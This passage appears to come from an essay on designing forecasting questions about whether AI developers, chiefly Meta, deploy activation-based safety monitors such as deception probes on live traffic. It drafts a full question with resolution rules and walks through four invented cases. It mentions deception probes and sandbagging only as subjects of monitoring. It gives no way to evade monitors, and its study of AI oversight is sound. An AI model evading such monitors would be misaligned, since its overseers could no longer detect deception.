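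The question "Will Anthropic meet its interpretability goal by October 1?" would therefore have ended in an argument. A better question would have been about a part of the goal that readers can check, such as whether every system card for a new Claude model between the two dates reports a result from an interpretability tool. Anthropic's summary suggests "yes", but "recent" has no start date, so a resolver should still read the cards. The question should also quote the goal as it stood on a given day, because Anthropic warns that its roadmaps may change, and it revised part of this goal in July.

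OpenAI has made a related promise to report, in future system cards, the results of its tests of whether a model's written reasoning can be monitored. The promise applies as long as such monitoring remains an important part of its safety strategy, which OpenAI itself judges. OpenAI has also added results to already published cards. A sentence in an old card can therefore be much newer than the card, which matters when a resolver is dating a use.

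### What the remedies cost

| Remedy | What it helps with | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked list of sources | Disclosures outside the system card, and conflicts between documents | More to search, and more chances of a false yes |
| Archived copies | Documents that developers edit or remove | Someone has to save them at the time |
| Grace period | Late disclosures | Forecasters wait longer for their scores |
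| Direct query to the developer | Vague wording and missing dates | The developer may not reply |
| Void outcome | Contradictory evidence | Lost forecasts, and possibly a bias toward "yes" |
| Expert panel | Deciding whether a tool fits the definition | Fees, delay and reliance on the panel's opinion |
| Paired questions | Separating adoption from disclosure | Twice the forecasting work |

A longer list of sources is usually worth the risk of more false yeses. In the earlier example with 1,000 questions, suppose the longer list raises the disclosure rate from 0.6 to 0.8 and the chance of a false yes from 5% to 8%. False noes fall from 280 to 140, while false yeses rise only from 15 to 24. The right order for the sources depends on the developer. For Anthropic, Risk Reports belong near the top, since its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has separate sections on their redactions and external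 review.

Archived copies are easy to obtain, but they show only that a sentence was online on a certain day, not when the probe started running. Bosse and colleagues describe how two agents handled a question about whether a US government page would list certain grants in a given period. Gemini relied on the current page and its "last updated" date, while Opus 4.5, with some instructions, retrieved archived copies from the period itself.

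Under the earlier assumptions, a 12-month grace period would raise the share of eventually disclosed uses that are public in time from 65% to 91%. At least one question creator has allowed a year. Manifold's *What is the largest annual revenue a single company will get via* concerns revenue from mechanistic interpretability in 2028, and its creator plans to resolve it on January 1, 2030. Forecasting should still close at the original deadline. Otherwise, the best scores in the extra year will go to whoever notices the disclosure first.

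Asking the developer directly could save a great deal of searching. Redwood Research expects that company employees could judge relatively easily whether Anthropic's forecast of AI that can automate AI research has come true. An engineer at Meta could similarly settle the probe question in one sentence. Asking is also one of the few ways to get a documented "no". The platform should accept only replies that it may publish. The draft question on sandbagging also accepts "credible private confirmation", which could bring in facts that no document contains, but forecasters could not check a resolution based on it.

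Void outcomes should be rare, because voiding every question on which the developer was silent would bias the remaining questions toward "yes". The 50% outcome in the OpenAI weights market isn't a good substitute, because it gives a perfect Brier score of 0 to someone who answered 50% out of ignorance. A forecaster who had worked out that OpenAI shared the weights and answered 95% would get a worse score of 0.20.

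Paired questions, one about use and one about disclosure, distinguish the two forecasters who both gave the Meta question 27% for opposite reasons. The first forecaster answers 90% on use and 27% on disclosure, and the second answers 30% and 27%. If false yeses are negligible, dividing each forecaster's disclosure answer by their use answer gives their estimate of the disclosure rate, which is 30% for the first and 90% for the second.

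When nobody has published anything, the question about use could be resolved at a probability, as Manifold allows. A panel of experts could estimate the chance that Meta used probes, and the question would resolve at their average estimate. If the panel is well calibrated, so that events it rates at 60% happen 60% of the time, its estimates will match the real rate of use over many questions, without a bias toward "no". However, nobody could check the panel's calibration without finding out what the developers had done.

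### Documents or expert judgement?

The main argument for resolving questions strictly from documents is that anyone can repeat the work. When the creator of the OpenAI weights market disappeared, the moderators had written criteria to follow. If the same happened with the deception market, the moderators would have to guess what its creator meant by a good definition. Strict resolution also protects people who relied on the wording. The creator of the first OpenAI market thought GPT-4 missed the point of the question but still resolved it by the wording.

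The same market is a good argument for expert judgement. Its "yes" was correct by the criteria but didn't show whether OpenAI would build a model for alignment researchers. A panel of experts could have decided that GPT-4 didn't count. In a question about "linear probes", a panel could also have accepted OpenAI's "activation classifiers" if the question writer's purpose was clear.

But forecasters then have to predict how the panel will rule, and a judge with a stake in the outcome is a problem. In Manifold's *Will OpenAI allow near full access to the weights of their best-trained*, the creator deals with this by admitting the question is subjective, inviting requests for clarification and promising not to trade.

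Expert judgement does little to reveal undisclosed use, since a panel relying on system cards will miss any probes the cards leave out. Experts are more useful for deciding what a published sentence means. It is probably best to require published evidence that a use occurred and let a panel decide whether the tool fits the definition.

### A question for December 31, 2028

OpenAI and Google have already disclosed that they monitor activations on released models, which settles the question of whether they ever will. A question about Meta is still suitable. The wording below defines the monitoring tool by what it does.

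> Will published evidence show that Meta used an activation-based safeguard on live traffic to a released model between January 1, 2027 and December 31, 2028?
>
> 1. "Meta" includes its subsidiaries and any company that takes over its language models.
> 2. A released model is a language model that people outside Meta can use through Meta's own apps, websites or API. Copies that others run on their own machines do not count.
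> 3. The safeguard must be a component separate from the model's ordinary process of writing an answer. It must read the internal activations of the model that people are using and produce a score, label or verdict that can lead to a flag, a block, a stopped answer or an investigation. Its name does not matter. Tools that read only text or next-token scores do not count.
> 4. The safeguard must have run on some share of real users' traffic during the period. A trial counts only if it lasted at least 30 days. If a source describes the safeguard as deployed and gives no duration, resolvers will assume that it was not a trial.
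> 5. The following sources count, ranked from highest to lowest: (a) Meta's publications, and papers or posts by named Meta employees; (b) published findings by a regulator, court or outside evaluator that checked the use; (c) a written reply from Meta that the platform may publish; (d) news reports that quote an internal document or a named current or former employee. If sources conflict, resolvers will use the one more specific about the model and date, or the higher-ranked one if they are equally specific.
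> 6. Forecasting closes on December 31, 2028. Sources published by December 31, 2029 count if they show that the use took place during the period.
> 7. In January 2029, the platform will ask Meta whether it used such a safeguard during the period, and from what date. It will publish the query and any reply it has permission to publish. A missing reply is not evidence either way.
> 8. Three reviewers who have not forecast on the question will decide by majority whether a source meets points 2 to 4, and will publish their reasons.
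> 9. The question resolves "yes" as soon as a source qualifies, and "no" on January 1, 2030 if none has. The platform will label a "no" as documented if a source under (a) to (c) states that Meta used no such safeguard, and as undocumented otherwise. The question is void only if Meta had no released model during the period, or if equally specific sources of the same rank contradict each other.
> 10. The platform will save copies of Meta's system cards at release, on December 31, 2028 and on December 31, 2029. It will save any other source when a resolver cites it.
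>
> Companion question: Did Meta use such a safeguard during the period, whether or not anyone published evidence of it? This resolves the same way as the main question if that resolves "yes" or a documented "no". After an undocumented "no", it resolves at the average of the three reviewers' probabilities. It is void if the main question is void.

The title includes the words "published evidence" so that nobody mistakes the forecast for a plain estimate of adoption. The labels on a "no" don't affect scores on the main question, but they determine how the companion question resolves and let later researchers distinguish denials from silence. The procedure would take far longer than the 15 minutes that Metaculus normally allows, so it suits a tournament that pays its resolvers.

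### Four test cases

In the first invented case, Meta publishes a system card in March 2028 describing a one-off analysis. Its researchers trained a probe to detect deception and ran it on 500 test conversations before releasing the model. The source qualifies under point 5, the model qualifies under point 2, and the probe reads activations. But test conversations aren't users' traffic, so the card fails point 4 and the question stays open. If no other evidence appears, the question resolves to an undocumented "no". The same card would resolve a question about release assessment to "yes". The reviewers might also raise their estimates for the companion question, since Meta has shown that it can build a probe.

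In the second case, Meta employees publish a paper in July 2028, before the deadline. The resolver sets aside its experiments under points 2 and 4 because they use an old model whose weights anyone can download. But the abstract says Meta has deployed the probes in its assistant app, and the paper explains that they read the activations of the model that answers the user. The paper gives no duration, which point 4 allows, so the question resolves "yes" that month. If the paper had only called the probes "production-ready", the question would have stayed open.

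In the third case, Meta writes in a September 2028 card that "classifiers" monitor conversations with its assistant for cyber abuse. This meets points 2 and 4, but the classifiers may read only text. The resolver follows the card's references and searches Meta's papers for the same system. If Meta says in one of them that these classifiers read activations, the paper and the card together are enough for a "yes". If not, the platform's query in January 2029 may settle it. If Meta doesn't reply and publishes nothing more by the end of 2029, the question resolves to an undocumented "no".

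The reviewers shouldn't fill the gap by assuming that Meta does what other developers do. The post *Rogue AI agents* could easily lead a reader to make this kind of mistake. It describes OpenAI's activation classifiers, which inspect the model's internal activity at every token, and then mentions Anthropic's "separate safety classifiers" as further progress on the same front. That phrase doesn't establish that Anthropic's classifiers also read activations.

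In the last case, Meta publishes nothing relevant before the deadline. The question closes to new forecasts but doesn't resolve yet. On June 30, 2029, Meta writes in a blog post that it has run activation probes on conversations with its assistant since October 2028. The post is published within the grace period and dates the use to before the deadline, so the question resolves "yes". If only system cards published by the deadline had counted, the question would have resolved "no" here and in the second case, although Meta was using probes in both.

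If Meta had written only that it "now" runs probes, the post would not show that it ran them in 2028. The platform could ask Meta for the start date, but without an answer or another source by the end of 2029, the question would resolve "no".
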